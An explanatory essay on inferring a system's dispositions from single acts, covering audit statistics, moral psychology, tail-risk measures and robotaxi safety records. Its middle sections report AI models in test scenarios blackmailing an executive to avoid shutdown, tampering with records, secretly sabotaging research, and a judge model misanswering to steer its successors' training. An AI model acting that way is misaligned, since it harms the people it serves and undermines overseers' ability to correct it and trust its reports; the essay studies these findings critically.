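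Trained networks are much harder. *AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), discusses a trained model with only 432 parameters, or adjustable numbers, and states that matching sampling on most models of this kind would be a major breakthrough. Large language models have billions of parameters. According to AIcrowd, a platform for research contests, ARC's methods also become less effective as networks get deeper, even when the networks are random. The two organisations have launched a public contest to improve the methods, with at least $100,000 in prizes, according to ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. ARC's approach may eventually reveal dangers that no test input would, but it cannot yet do so for the models people use.

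### Choosing tests in the light of earlier results

Testers rarely plan every test in advance. They look at the first results, concentrate on whatever seems weak, and stop when they are satisfied. This is a good way to find faults efficiently, but it invalidates many standard statistical tests.

A test with a 5% error rate should wrongly condemn a sound system one time in 20. If the tester checks the result at ten evenly spaced points and stops as soon as it looks bad, the error rate rises to about 19%. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that a tester who never stops checking is certain to condemn the system eventually. Choosing the inputs can also distort the result. A tester who keeps returning to a weak spot will record more failures than ordinary users would meet, so her failure rate is not an estimate of the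 system's average.

Zhou and colleagues solve the first problem by treating an audit as a series of bets. Suppose a company claims that its system is right at least 90% of the time on every sizeable group of inputs. An auditor starts with an imaginary $1. Before each test she chooses a group, then draws an input from it at random. If the system fails, her money is multiplied by 4, and if it succeeds, by 2/3. If the system is right exactly 90% of the time, the expected multiplier is

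0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 1

so she cannot expect to make a profit, whichever group she chooses and whenever she stops. If the system is better than the company claims, she can expect to lose. The chance that her money ever reaches $20 is therefore at most one in 20. If it does, she can reject the company's claim with an error rate of no more than 5%, however often she has looked at the results. Three failures and two successes would be enough, since 4³ × (2/3)² is about 28.

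If the auditor does not make a profit, the system may be sound, or she may have looked in the wrong places. Zhou and colleagues therefore add a second claim, that after a set number of tests the auditor will have found a weak spot and will draw all her later tests from it. If the system still does well after that point, she can reject this claim too, and the system passes her audit. Passing is evidence that the system has no weak spots only if her strategy would eventually find any that existed. In their experiments, auditors who followed a fixed plan often passed systems that had a weak spot.

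Zhou and colleagues also audited software that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as their housing, from clinical notes. It agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but its accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. An automated auditor that learned from each result soon concentrated on the weak categories, even though it wasn't given the list of categories. In another experiment, an auditor that was given the location of the weak spot in advance could sometimes expose it with only 15 to 25 tests.

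These savings were possible because the weak spots were common. Zhou and colleagues looked only for groups that made up at least 5% of inputs, so a system could pass their audit and still fail every time on a group that made up one input in a million.

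## What one bad act shows about the system

A single bad act proves that the system's worst possible act is at least that bad. It is much harder to say whether the act justifies a label such as "dishonest", because that label describes a disposition, a standing tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances. A shop assistant who takes £20 from the till may steal every week, or this may be the only dishonest thing she has ever done.

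One bad act can reveal a fault in every machine of the same design, as one confirmed wrong answer did for the Pentium chip. People differ from one another and from one day to the next, so a single act by one person is weaker evidence of how others will act, or how that person will act another day.

### Why immoral acts seem more telling

In 1979 the psychologists Glenn Reeder and Marilynn Brewer proposed that observers expect a dishonest person to behave honestly much of the time, but don't expect an honest person to steal. Honesty is often convenient, and a thief has good reason to look trustworthy. A theft is therefore much stronger evidence of dishonesty than paying for one's shopping is of honesty.

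The reverse is true of ability. One brilliant game is better evidence of how good a chess player is than one poor game, because a strong player can lose to a beginner through carelessness, but a beginner cannot beat a grandmaster by trying harder.

John Skowronski and Donal Carlston tested this idea in experiments in 1987 and reviewed the rival explanations in 1989. Their participants gave more weight to bad acts than to good ones when judging honesty, but more weight to good performances when judging intelligence. This counts against the simpler theory that bad news always makes a stronger impression. Skowronski and Carlston argued that an act carries weight if people with one trait are much more likely to do it than people with the opposite trait.

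Suppose an observer thinks that 95% of honest people and 60% of dishonest people would hand in a lost wallet, and that the two groups are equally large. Someone who hands it in then has only a 61% chance of being honest (95 / (95 + 60)), while someone who keeps it has an 89% chance of being dishonest (40 / (40 + 5)).

In *Attention and weight in person perception* (Fiske, 1980), 126 students viewed slides of 16 people behaving in more or less sociable and public-spirited ways. They then rated how likeable each person was. Negative acts and extreme acts influenced the ratings most, and the students looked at them for longer.

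The extra weight people give immoral acts when judging someone may depend on how extreme the acts are. According to *You are fair, but I expect you to also behave unfairly*, people expect a moderately fair person to be unfair now and then. A small lapse therefore reveals little about that person, even if a large one would reveal a lot.

### Acts as signals of character

Uhlmann, Pizarro and Diermeier (2015), in *A Person-Centered Approach to Moral Judgment*, argue that people who judge an act are often trying to find out what the person is like. They therefore care most about acts that seem to reveal character, even when those acts do little harm. In one experiment, participants imagined hiring an executive. They would rather pay one candidate an extra $1 million in salary than hire another whose demands included a $40,000 marble table. They thought someone who asked for the table would put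 his own interests before the company's.

People can judge one act to be worse than another but think it reveals less about the person's character. Participants thought it more immoral for a man to beat up his girlfriend than her cat, but they judged the man who beat up the cat to be more cold-hearted and sadistic. They also thought that a manager who mistreated only his Black employees revealed more about his character than one who mistreated all his employees, although the second manager harmed far more people.

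People can think an act is right and still think badly of the person who did it. Participants thought that throwing an injured man off a sinking lifeboat was the correct way to save the other passengers, but they suspected that a passenger who did so wanted mainly to save himself.

Uhlmann and colleagues explain that an act seems informative about a person if it is rare, requires a sacrifice or has few possible motives. A wish to be admired could explain a gift to charity, but not beating a cat. Observers also care whether the person seems to endorse the act. They blame someone less for an attack made in an uncontrollable rage, apparently because they assume he would rather not have such rages.

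These experiments show what people infer from an act, but not whether those inferences are right. The inference in the cat case has some independent support, since Uhlmann and colleagues cite research linking cruelty to animals with a lack of empathy and later antisocial behaviour. The inference in the marble table case is more doubtful, because an executive who asks for one may only be vain, and $1 million is a lot to pay to avoid hiring someone vain.

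### How far one act should change an opinion

Bayes's rule gives the probability that a system is bad after it has done a certain act:

P(bad | act) = P(bad) × P(act | bad) / [P(bad) × P(act | bad) + P(ordinary) × P(act | ordinary)]

Suppose that 1% of systems are bad and commit a given bad act 20% of the time, while the rest commit it 0.1% of the time. Among 100,000 systems that each have one chance to commit it, the 1,000 bad ones produce 200 of these acts and the 99,000 ordinary ones produce 99. Seeing a system commit the act once therefore raises the probability that it is bad from 1% to 200/299, or 67%.

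One good act lowers the probability that the system is bad only from 1% to 0.8%, because ordinary systems almost always behave well and bad ones usually do too. After one bad act, it takes 24 good acts in a row to bring the probability back to 1%, if the acts are independent. With these numbers, people are right to give more weight to a bad act than to a good one.

The result is very sensitive to the assumptions, as this table shows.

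| Share of systems that are bad | Bad systems do the act | Ordinary systems do the act | Chance the system is bad after it does the act | Chance the system is bad after it refrains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 0.1% | 67% | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 20% | 0.1% | 17% | 0.08% |
| 1% | 20% | 1% | 17% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 90% | 65% | 1.4% | 0.3% |

In the last row, the situation pushes most systems into the act, as Milgram's experiment pushed 65% of his volunteers to give the maximum shock. Seeing a system commit the act then tells us almost nothing about it, and we would learn more from seeing it refrain.

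A bad act may disqualify a system even if it doesn't distinguish that system from its peers. If 65% of a factory's fire doors jam, a door that jams is no worse than most of the others, but nobody should install it. Bayes's rule, used this way, compares a system with other systems, while a buyer may need to compare it with a fixed standard.

How the act came to light also matters. Suppose an investigator examines 1,000 acts by one system and reports only that at least one was bad. About 63% of ordinary systems would have at least one bad act in 1,000, and so would practically every bad system. The report therefore raises the probability that the system is bad from 1% to just 1.6%. If the investigator adds that exactly one of the 1,000 acts was bad, the system is almost certainly ordinary, because a bad system would have committed about 200 bad acts. The same act can count for or against a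 system, depending on how many others the investigator examined.

### Mosquitoes and the West Nile virus

People can also extend a label from one system to its whole kind. The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie studies generic sentences, which describe a kind without a word such as "all", "most" or "some". People accept "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus", although about 99% of mosquitoes do not carry it, but reject "books are paperbacks", although most books are.

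Leslie's explanation is that people generalise more readily about some properties than others. A few cases are enough if the property is striking, usually because it is dangerous or horrifying, and the other members of the kind seem disposed to have it too. For example, a mosquito that doesn't carry a virus could still pick it up and pass it on. Leslie thinks people generalise this way by default, without having to learn to. This helps them avoid dangerous animals such as tigers without first finding out what share of them eat people. In later work, she argues that the same tendency contributes to prejudice when people blame a whole ethnic or religious group for the crimes of a few members.

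Other researchers think danger is not essential. The linguist Ariel Cohen proposed that some generics are comparisons. On his view, "Dutchmen are good sailors" can be true if Dutchmen are more likely than other people to be good sailors, even if few of them are. Mosquitoes likewise carry the virus more often than other insects do.

Michael Henry Tessler and Noah Goodman developed a mathematical model of generics in which listeners consider how common a property is across many kinds. Most kinds of animal never carry the West Nile virus, so a kind in which even 1% carry it stands out. Their model needs no special rule for harmful properties.

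Rachel Sterken, another philosopher, argues that Leslie's conditions face systematic counterexamples. "Dogs kill people" may be one. Some dogs do and many others could, but plenty of people would not accept the sentence.

These disagreements are about why people accept such sentences, but the effect on listeners is clearer. In 2010 Andrei Cimpian and colleagues told participants what share of an invented species had some feature, and asked whether a generic sentence about it was true. Participants often accepted the sentence when the share was well below 100%, especially if the feature was dangerous or distinctive. But when other participants heard only the generic sentence, they assumed that nearly every member of the species had the feature. A speaker who knows a harm is rare can therefore lead a listener to think it is common, using a sentence that neither would call false.

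### The blackmail experiment

In June 2025 Anthropic published a study of agentic misalignment, its term for AI agents deliberately harming the organisation they work for. The researchers gave 16 models from several companies access to email at fictional firms. In the best-known scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive was about to shut it down and that he was having an affair. The researchers had written the scenario so that blackmail looked like the only way to stop him.

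They ran the scenario 100 times with each model and counted how often it threatened to reveal the affair. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, reproduces some of the results:

| Model | Share of runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |

Some models blackmailed much less often. OpenAI's o3 did so 9% of the time and its o4-mini 1%, in versions of the scenario that the researchers adapted for them.

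The models did no harm when the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict between the model's goal and the company's. Either one alone led to some blackmail. Instructions not to use personal information as leverage reduced the rate of blackmail but did not eliminate it.

The Decoder, a news site, reports that models misbehaved more often when they seemed to believe the situation was real. In one version, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the scenario was real and 7% of those in which it wrote that the scenario was a test. This is suggestive, but the researchers did not control what the model believed, so something else that varied between the runs could have affected both its belief and its behaviour.

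### How the results were reported

Anthropic was fairly careful in its summary, writing that models from all the developers had resorted to harmful behaviour "in at least some cases" when there was no other way to reach their goals. According to *Anthropic says most AI models, not just Claude, will resort to blackmail*, the company also said that its results did not reflect typical or likely use of these models at the time.

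News reports repeated the 96% figure but left out much of its context. The headline of Nolan (2025), *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, gives the highest rate correctly but does not mention that it came from one fictional situation. NDTV wrote that Claude Opus 4 had blackmailed developers "in 96% of scenarios", but the figure was the share of runs of a single scenario. It measured how consistently the model responded to one input, not how many different inputs would lead to blackmail.

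Çelebi (2025), in *Anthropic finds*, reported that 96% of top AI models had chosen blackmail. That would be impossible with 16 models, since 15 of 16 is 94% and 16 of 16 is 100%.

The title of Harvey (2025), *Anthropic Says All AI Models Will Resort to Blackmail if Need Be*, gives no figures. The word "all" makes the claim stronger than a generic statement about AI models, which would allow exceptions. "If need be" preserves part of the experiment's condition, but a reader could easily conclude that any chatbot might try blackmail in ordinary use, which the experiment did not show.

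### Anecdotes and missing comparisons

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK government's AI Security Institute criticise this study and others like it. They compare research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers do not want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language.

The most famous evidence from attempts to teach chimpanzees sign language was anecdotal. A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water" and "bird" when she first saw a swan. Her trainers took this as an invented name, but they had not worked out how often such a pair of signs would occur by chance. Enthusiasm faded after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. The recordings showed that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it.

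Summerfield and colleagues find a similar problem in a well-known story about GPT-4, which supposedly hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and lied to him by claiming to be blind. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.

Summerfield and colleagues object that the blackmail study's scenario ruled out other solutions and put the model under strong pressure, so it reveals little about how often a model would blackmail someone in real use. More generally, they want researchers to include comparisons that could rule out more ordinary explanations. For example, some experiments tell a model to finish a task at all costs and also to shut itself down. If it sometimes carries on, researchers may say that it is resisting shutdown. As a comparison, Summerfield and colleagues suggest telling a model to recommend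 one dessert but also telling it that another is better. If it wavers in the same way, the shutdown result may show only how the model handles conflicting instructions.

This comparison would be useful, but the result might not be very reassuring. A model that treats a threat to somebody's marriage as a trivial choice is dangerous even if it has no goal of surviving. In Christiano's terms, its failure would be closer to benign than malign, and would need a different remedy.

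Researchers who search for failures often reply that they want to know what a system can do, not how often it does it. An engineer learns something important when a model bridge collapses in a wind tunnel, even if she chose the wind speed to make it collapse. Summerfield and colleagues discuss a study in which an AI agent traded on inside information and concealed it. The study openly presents this single example as an "existence proof".

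Summerfield and colleagues agree that anecdotes can draw attention to a risk. But they point out that when a tennis player calls a ball out that was in, one call isn't enough to tell whether she is a cheat or made a mistake. Only a pattern of calls would show whether she is likely to do it again.

That is a good objection to drawing a conclusion from one transcript. It has less force against the blackmail study, in which Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96 of 100 runs. The researchers also ran the scenario without the threat and the conflict of goals, and the harm disappeared. Summerfield and colleagues say that not all their criticisms apply to every study. But the blackmail study doesn't estimate how often real users would put a model in a similar position, so the 96% is one entry in a profile of the model's behavior, not an overall rate.

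### What happened when Anthropic trained the behaviour away

Developers try to correct a failure once they know about it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic did so. Anthropic started with Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of runs, averaged over three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

Researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining similar temptations, which lowered the rate only to 15%. They then used examples in which the AI also discussed its values and its reasons for declining, and the rate fell to about 3%.

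However, training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in automated audits that covered a wider range of situations. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 partly on such cases, and its blackmail rate was near zero. But in situations very unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no training on those cases.

A good test result is weaker evidence that a model is sound once its developer has trained it on similar cases. Suppose half of all models have some general flaw, and flawed models resort to blackmail in 80% of runs while sound ones never do. One run without blackmail lowers the probability that a model is flawed from 50% to 17%. If training then reduces the blackmail rate of flawed models to 1% without removing the flaw, a run without blackmail lowers the probability only to 49.7%.

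Training on examples less like the test worked better. Kutasov and colleagues wrote conversations in which a human user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives careful advice. Training on these conversations improved the test results as much as training on a set of test-like examples 28 times as large, and the model also did better on the wider audit. The researchers suggest that the model had learned some of the reasons for behaving well, not just what to do in one kind of story.

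The experiments also suggest why the models misbehaved. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 did considerably more harm when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think the model read the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in fiction might. They blame a gap in its safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats and hardly covered agents that use tools. Ars Technica's headline, *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026), mentions the fiction but not the gap in training.

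If this explanation is right, the blackmail was good evidence that the safety training did not cover work as an agent, but it did little to show a general wish to survive. Kutasov and colleagues warn that Opus 4.5's score of 0% on these tests does not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere.

### Later searches for failures

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new kinds of failure in more recent models. They invented situations in which an agent could do harm, refined the promising ones, and ran each of the main agent scenarios 20 times per model. An AI model sorted the results.

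In one scenario, a company founder wants to hide a payment to himself. GPT-5.5 tampered with the company's records in 13 of 20 runs. In one run it refused to send investors a misleading notice, and in another it sent the notice but later, against the founder's instructions, warned them not to rely on it. Someone who saw only one of these transcripts might call the model an accomplice, an honest assistant or an informer.

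In another scenario, an agent disagreed with an experiment at an AI company. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs and Kimi K2.6 in one, while ten other models never did. Lynch and colleagues had refined the scenario mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so a different scenario might have led a different model to sabotage the work. By the rule of three, 20 runs without sabotage also rule out only rates above about 15%. Lynch and colleagues conclude that 20 runs are enough to show that a behaviour recurs in a model, but not to rank models by how often it occurs.

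Unintended acts also occur outside such invented stories. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several from the company's own testing and everyday work, all with minimal real-world impact.

Lynch and colleagues also ran an experiment with the kind of comparison that Summerfield and colleagues had asked for. They asked AI models to judge 18 transcripts in which another model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. The judges had to say whether that model had complied, so the correct answer was always no. The researchers told some judges that transcripts marked "no" would be used to train future models not to act as the model in the transcript had. They told others that transcripts marked "yes" would be used this way.

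Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong answer 74% of the time when the correct one would discourage refusals, but only 3% of the time when the wrong one would discourage compliance. Each figure comes from 90 attempts on the same transcripts, so neither random error nor the difficulty of the question can explain the gap. This is much stronger evidence of a disposition than a single striking transcript. But the evidence covers only refusals that Claude models tend to approve of, because in all 18 a Claude model refused to take part in mass surveillance or in experiments meant to distress AI systems.

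## How frequency and severity combine in a decision

Someone can know exactly how often two systems cause harm and how severe the harm is, and still be unsure which to use. Suppose systems C and D each perform 1,000 acts. C causes 1 unit of harm in every act. D causes no harm in 999 acts and 1,000 units of harm in the remaining one.

| | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | 1 |
| Median | 1 | 0 |
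| 95th percentile | 1 | 0 |
| Average over the worst 1% of acts | 1 | 100 |
| Worst act | 1 | 1,000 |

Which system is better depends on what the harm is. If the harm is the number of dust specks on a silicon wafer, and a single speck makes a wafer worthless, C spoils all 1,000 wafers and D spoils only one, so a chip factory should choose D, as the median suggests. If the harm is pounds lost by a large company, C and D cost the same, and the company needs only the average to compare them. But if the harm is radiation from a medical scanner, and a dose of 1 does nothing noticeable while a dose of 1,000 kills, a hospital should choose C. Only the last two rows of the table show D as worse.

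### Percentiles and tail averages

The 95th percentile is the lowest level of harm that at least 95% of acts do not exceed. Bankers apply the same idea to losses and call it "value at risk". The percentile shows where the tail begins but not how harmful the acts in the tail are. Even D's 99.9th percentile is 0, and it would still be 0 if the one bad act caused a harm of a million.

The tail average corrects this by taking the mean harm of all the acts in the tail. D's worst 1% consists of ten acts, one with a harm of 1,000 and nine with none, so its tail average is 100.

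In 1999 the mathematician Philippe Artzner and three colleagues listed conditions that a sensible measure of financial risk should meet. One is that the measured risk of two holdings combined should never exceed the sum of their separate risks. Percentiles can break this rule. Suppose each of two loans has a 4% chance of losing £100. Each loan loses nothing 96% of the time, so its 95th percentile loss is £0. If the loans fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.96², or about 8%, so the 95th percentile loss for the pair is £100. If a bank required this figure to be zero, two departments could each make one of the loans and meet the limit, while the bank as a whole exceeded it. The tail average over the worst 5% of cases is £80 for each loan and about £103 for the pair, which is below the £160 sum.

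In 2000 Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev made the tail average much easier to use by showing that

tail average = min over t of [t + (1/β) × mean of max(h − t, 0)]

where h is the harm of an act, β is the fraction of acts in the tail, and t is any trial threshold. For D and the worst 1%, t = 0 gives 0 + 100 × 1 = 100, and every other threshold gives more. An investor can therefore search for the threshold and the safest mix of investments at the same time. If the losses come from a list of scenarios, this is a linear program, which the simplex method can solve.

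Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) apply these measures to AI agents in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*. They asked eight models to download trade records from an unreliable data service and scored them from 0 to 1 on how well the submitted records matched the true ones. GPT-4o had the fifth-best average but scored 0 on its worst run, whereas the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 never scored below 0.787. A company that needs a usable file every night has good reason to prefer Haiku, whichever model has the better average.

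### One scale from the average to the worst act

The average and the worst act are the two ends of one scale. If the tail includes all the acts, the tail average is the ordinary average. As the tail includes fewer acts, leaving only the most harmful, its average rises towards the harm of the worst act, unless all the acts are equally harmful.

| Fraction of acts in the tail | Tail average for C | Tail average for D |
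|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 |
| 10% | 1 | 10 |
| 1% | 1 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 1,000 |

Somebody still has to choose the fraction, and the choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose a third system does a harm of 150 in each of ten acts out of 1,000 and none in the rest. It looks worse than D if we average harm over the worst 1% of acts (150 against 100), but much better if we average over the worst 0.1% (150 against 1,000).

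The harm scale matters just as much. If mild nausea scores 1 and a death scores 1,000, then in the average, one death counts the same as 1,000 cases of mild nausea. Anyone who finds that absurd can either give death a much higher score and keep the average, or keep the scores and look at the tail, but doing both counts the same concern twice.

A tail average, like an ordinary average, depends on how often each kind of input occurs. If the kind of input that leads to D's bad act becomes twice as common, the tail average over the worst 1% doubles to 200. A tail average is also harder to measure than an ordinary average, because a test of 1,000 acts has only ten in its worst 1%.

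### Harms that stop everything

Multiplying the average harm per act by the number of acts gives the total harm only if the acts continue. Suppose a small firm has £600 in the bank and earns £2 on each job before losses. If it loses £1 on every job, like system C, it has £1,600 after 1,000 jobs. If it loses £1,000 on one job, like system D, it also ends with £1,600, provided it survives. But it would go bankrupt if the loss came in the first 199 jobs. If the loss is equally likely to come on any job, the chance of bankruptcy is about 20%.

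An insurer that covers 10,000 such firms can go by the average. It will pay out about £1,000 per firm, so it can charge each one slightly more than £1 a job. The firm then pays small, regular premiums instead of risking a loss that could ruin it. This works because the insurer can bear a loss that the firm cannot, and because a payout can replace lost money, although a payout to a dead patient's family can't compensate the patient.

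The average is a good guide when harms are small, reversible and numerous, or when the people who suffer them can be fully compensated. Rare, severe harms deserve more weight when a single one can end the whole process, or when it falls on someone whom later successes will not help. Judging by the worst possible act alone rarely works, because almost every option carries some tiny chance of disaster. A common compromise is to limit how often disasters may happen, as aviation regulators do, and then choose the remaining option with the best average.

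### Rawls and Harsanyi

The philosopher John Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi disagreed about how to make this choice for a whole society. Both asked which social arrangements people would choose if they did not know what their own position would be.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls argued that such people would first secure equal basic liberties and fair opportunities for everyone. They would then allow inequalities of income and wealth only if these benefited the worst-off. His argument draws on the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

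Rawls knew that maximin is usually a poor rule. He thought it reasonable only if the choosers have no sound basis for estimating probabilities, care little about getting more than the minimum they can guarantee themselves, and face alternatives with outcomes they could hardly accept. He believed that the choice of a society's basic institutions comes close to meeting these conditions. Maximising average welfare might permit slavery if it benefited enough other people, and nobody could reverse the choice after finding out they were a slave.

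Rawls also objected to adding up gains and losses across people. One person may sensibly accept pain today for a benefit tomorrow, but Rawls thought it a mistake to treat society in the same way, since the person who suffers is not the one who benefits.

Harsanyi argued against maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975). He imagined someone in New York with a tedious, badly paid job who is offered a much better one in Chicago, but must fly there to take it. The worst outcome of going is death in a plane crash, so under maximin this person should stay in New York, however unlikely a crash is. Harsanyi thought a sensible person would weigh each outcome by its probability. He argued that people who do not know their place in society should assume an equal chance of being anyone, and so should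 choose the arrangements with the highest average utility.

By utility, Harsanyi meant how much an outcome matters to a person, as shown partly by the risks they would take to gain or avoid it. An extra £100 usually adds more utility for a poor person than for a rich one, and slavery would have an extremely low utility. In his view, expected utility therefore already gives severe harms their proper weight, and maximin gives them far too much. Under maximin, a society in which all 1,000 people suffer a harm scored at 900 is better than one in which a single person suffers a harm scored at 1,000 and nobody else is harmed.

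Harsanyi also described two patients with pneumonia and only enough antibiotic for one. One patient is otherwise healthy, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. He thought Rawls's maximin principle would require giving the drug to the cancer patient, who is worse off. Rawls had replied to such examples in 1974 that maximin was not meant for small-scale decisions such as how a doctor should treat patients. Harsanyi found it strange that a basic moral principle should depend on the number of people involved.

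Harsanyi's examples refute maximin as a general rule, but Rawls did not claim it was one. They are less effective against Rawls's argument about basic institutions, where the losses could be intolerable and permanent. Harsanyi's strongest reply to that argument is that a large enough loss of utility would outweigh the gains in his calculation too. But that result depends on the figures, and Rawls did not want people's liberties to depend on such a calculation.

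Rawls's rule is also less extreme in practice than the word "maximin" suggests. He suggested judging a society by the prospects of its worst-off group as a whole, such as everyone with less than half the median income, rather than by its single unluckiest member. This is close to a tail average, and it leaves the same question of how large the tail should be.

### Cruise's crash and Waymo's crash rates

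In 2022 self-driving cars were still rare, and one explanation was that AI benchmarks rewarded average performance, while driving requires good performance in the worst case. American roads had about one death per 100 million miles. If drivers make 100 decisions a mile, that is one fatal decision in 10 billion. By comparison, the best AI models misread about one handwritten digit in 1,000.

That explanation is out of date, since Waymo now runs driverless taxis in 15 metropolitan areas. It also described the standard loosely, because one death per 100 million miles is an average rate for a very severe harm, not a limit on the worst a driver can do.

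One severe act can still end a robotaxi business. In October 2023, another vehicle hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw them into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car dragged the pedestrian and probably made the injuries worse, according to *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended the company's permits to carry the public and to test cars without a driver (California DMV, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). Within days, Cruise had taken all its driverless cars off the road (Hull and Welch, *GM’s Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles*, 2023).

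Besides the crash, the DMV's grounds included findings that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, according to CBS News. KQED reports that the company had failed to disclose full details of the collision.

One collision was weak evidence of Cruise's crash rate, particularly one that began with another vehicle. Teoh and colleagues note that this crash and a fatal 2018 crash involving an Uber test car helped shut down both companies' programmes, although such events may not be representative. But a regulator needs accurate crash reports to calculate any average, so a company that misleads it about one crash casts doubt on the rest of its record. The DMV could also lift a suspension later, but it could not undo a death that happened while it waited to act.

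Nobody outside Cruise could have checked whether its cars were safe on average, because calculating a crash rate requires knowing the miles driven. Companies must report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Its percentages and differences imply roughly these numbers of crashes:

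| Kind of crash | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Any injury | 180 | 1,020 | 82% |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 80 | 440 | 82% |

Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in general in the same areas. It leaves out freeways and weights the human crash rates towards the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for crashes with any injury, to account for the third or so that go unreported to the police.

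These are the company's own figures, but Teoh and colleagues got similar results with a different method. Two of them have long studied self-driving cars for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is funded by insurers. They read reports of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024, involving several companies, and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that met this test in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. That is 68% lower than the rate for human drivers, which was 4.06. For crashes with injuries the reduction was 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure of 82%.

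Because Waymo's cars do better at both levels of injury, the choice of harm scale hardly affects this comparison. The overall reduction stays between about 81% and 95%, however many minor injuries are counted as equal to a serious one. A city that wants fewer injuries on its ordinary streets has strong evidence in favour of these cars.

### What the crash rates leave out

A percentage reduction in crashes depends on how often human drivers crash as well as on how often the self-driving cars do. Waymo has more injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco (0.67) than in Phoenix (0.56), yet its reduction is 90% in San Francisco and only 71% in Phoenix, because human drivers have over three times as many such crashes per mile in San Francisco. The reduction also differs by type of crash, at 96% for injury crashes between vehicles at intersections but only 48% for rear-end injury crashes.

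The human average also includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues point out that beating this average does not make a car "safe". A passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a careful, sober friend needs a different comparison, which researchers cannot easily provide because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. Researchers can account for the age of the vehicles, though. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving recent models.

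Some of the reduction in injuries comes from Waymo cars driving with nobody inside. In the crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty, and the crashes involving empty cars were less likely to injure anyone. This cannot explain most of the reduction, because airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes in which an airbag inflated fell by as much as injuries did.

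A larger gap is that Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it has not driven far enough for a reliable one. In the study by Teoh and colleagues, human drivers were involved in a fatal crash about once in 45 million miles. At that rate, they would be involved in about six over the 271.3 million miles Waymo has driven. A fleet that was twice as safe would average about three, and chance could easily hide a difference that small. The table is therefore good evidence about injuries but much weaker evidence about deaths.

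Crash rates per mile also don't show whether crashes happen together. Suppose one city's drivers have about one crash a day, while another city's robotaxis have none for 999 days and then 1,000 on the same day, after a faulty software update. Both cities average one crash a day, but the second city's hospitals would be overwhelmed. Systems C and D differ in the same way, but across acts instead of days. Cars with the same software can all make the same mistake at once, which human drivers rarely do. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in November 2026 because some had entered closed freeway lanes or failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand.

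A car that drives into a work zone or passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone adds nothing to a crash rate, though it may have come close to killing someone. Chen (2026), in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, reports that federal regulators are examining whether a 2025 software recall stopped Waymo's cars from passing stopped school buses.

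On 11 November 2026, after repeated incidents in construction zones, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways without waiting for a fatal crash there. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, quotes the DMV's finding of "an imminent hazard to public safety" and adds that Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market. The ban is consistent with Waymo's good record, because the published comparison covers only surface streets. In 2023 the DMV had stopped all of Cruise's driverless operations, but it barred Waymo only from the roads where its cars had gone wrong.
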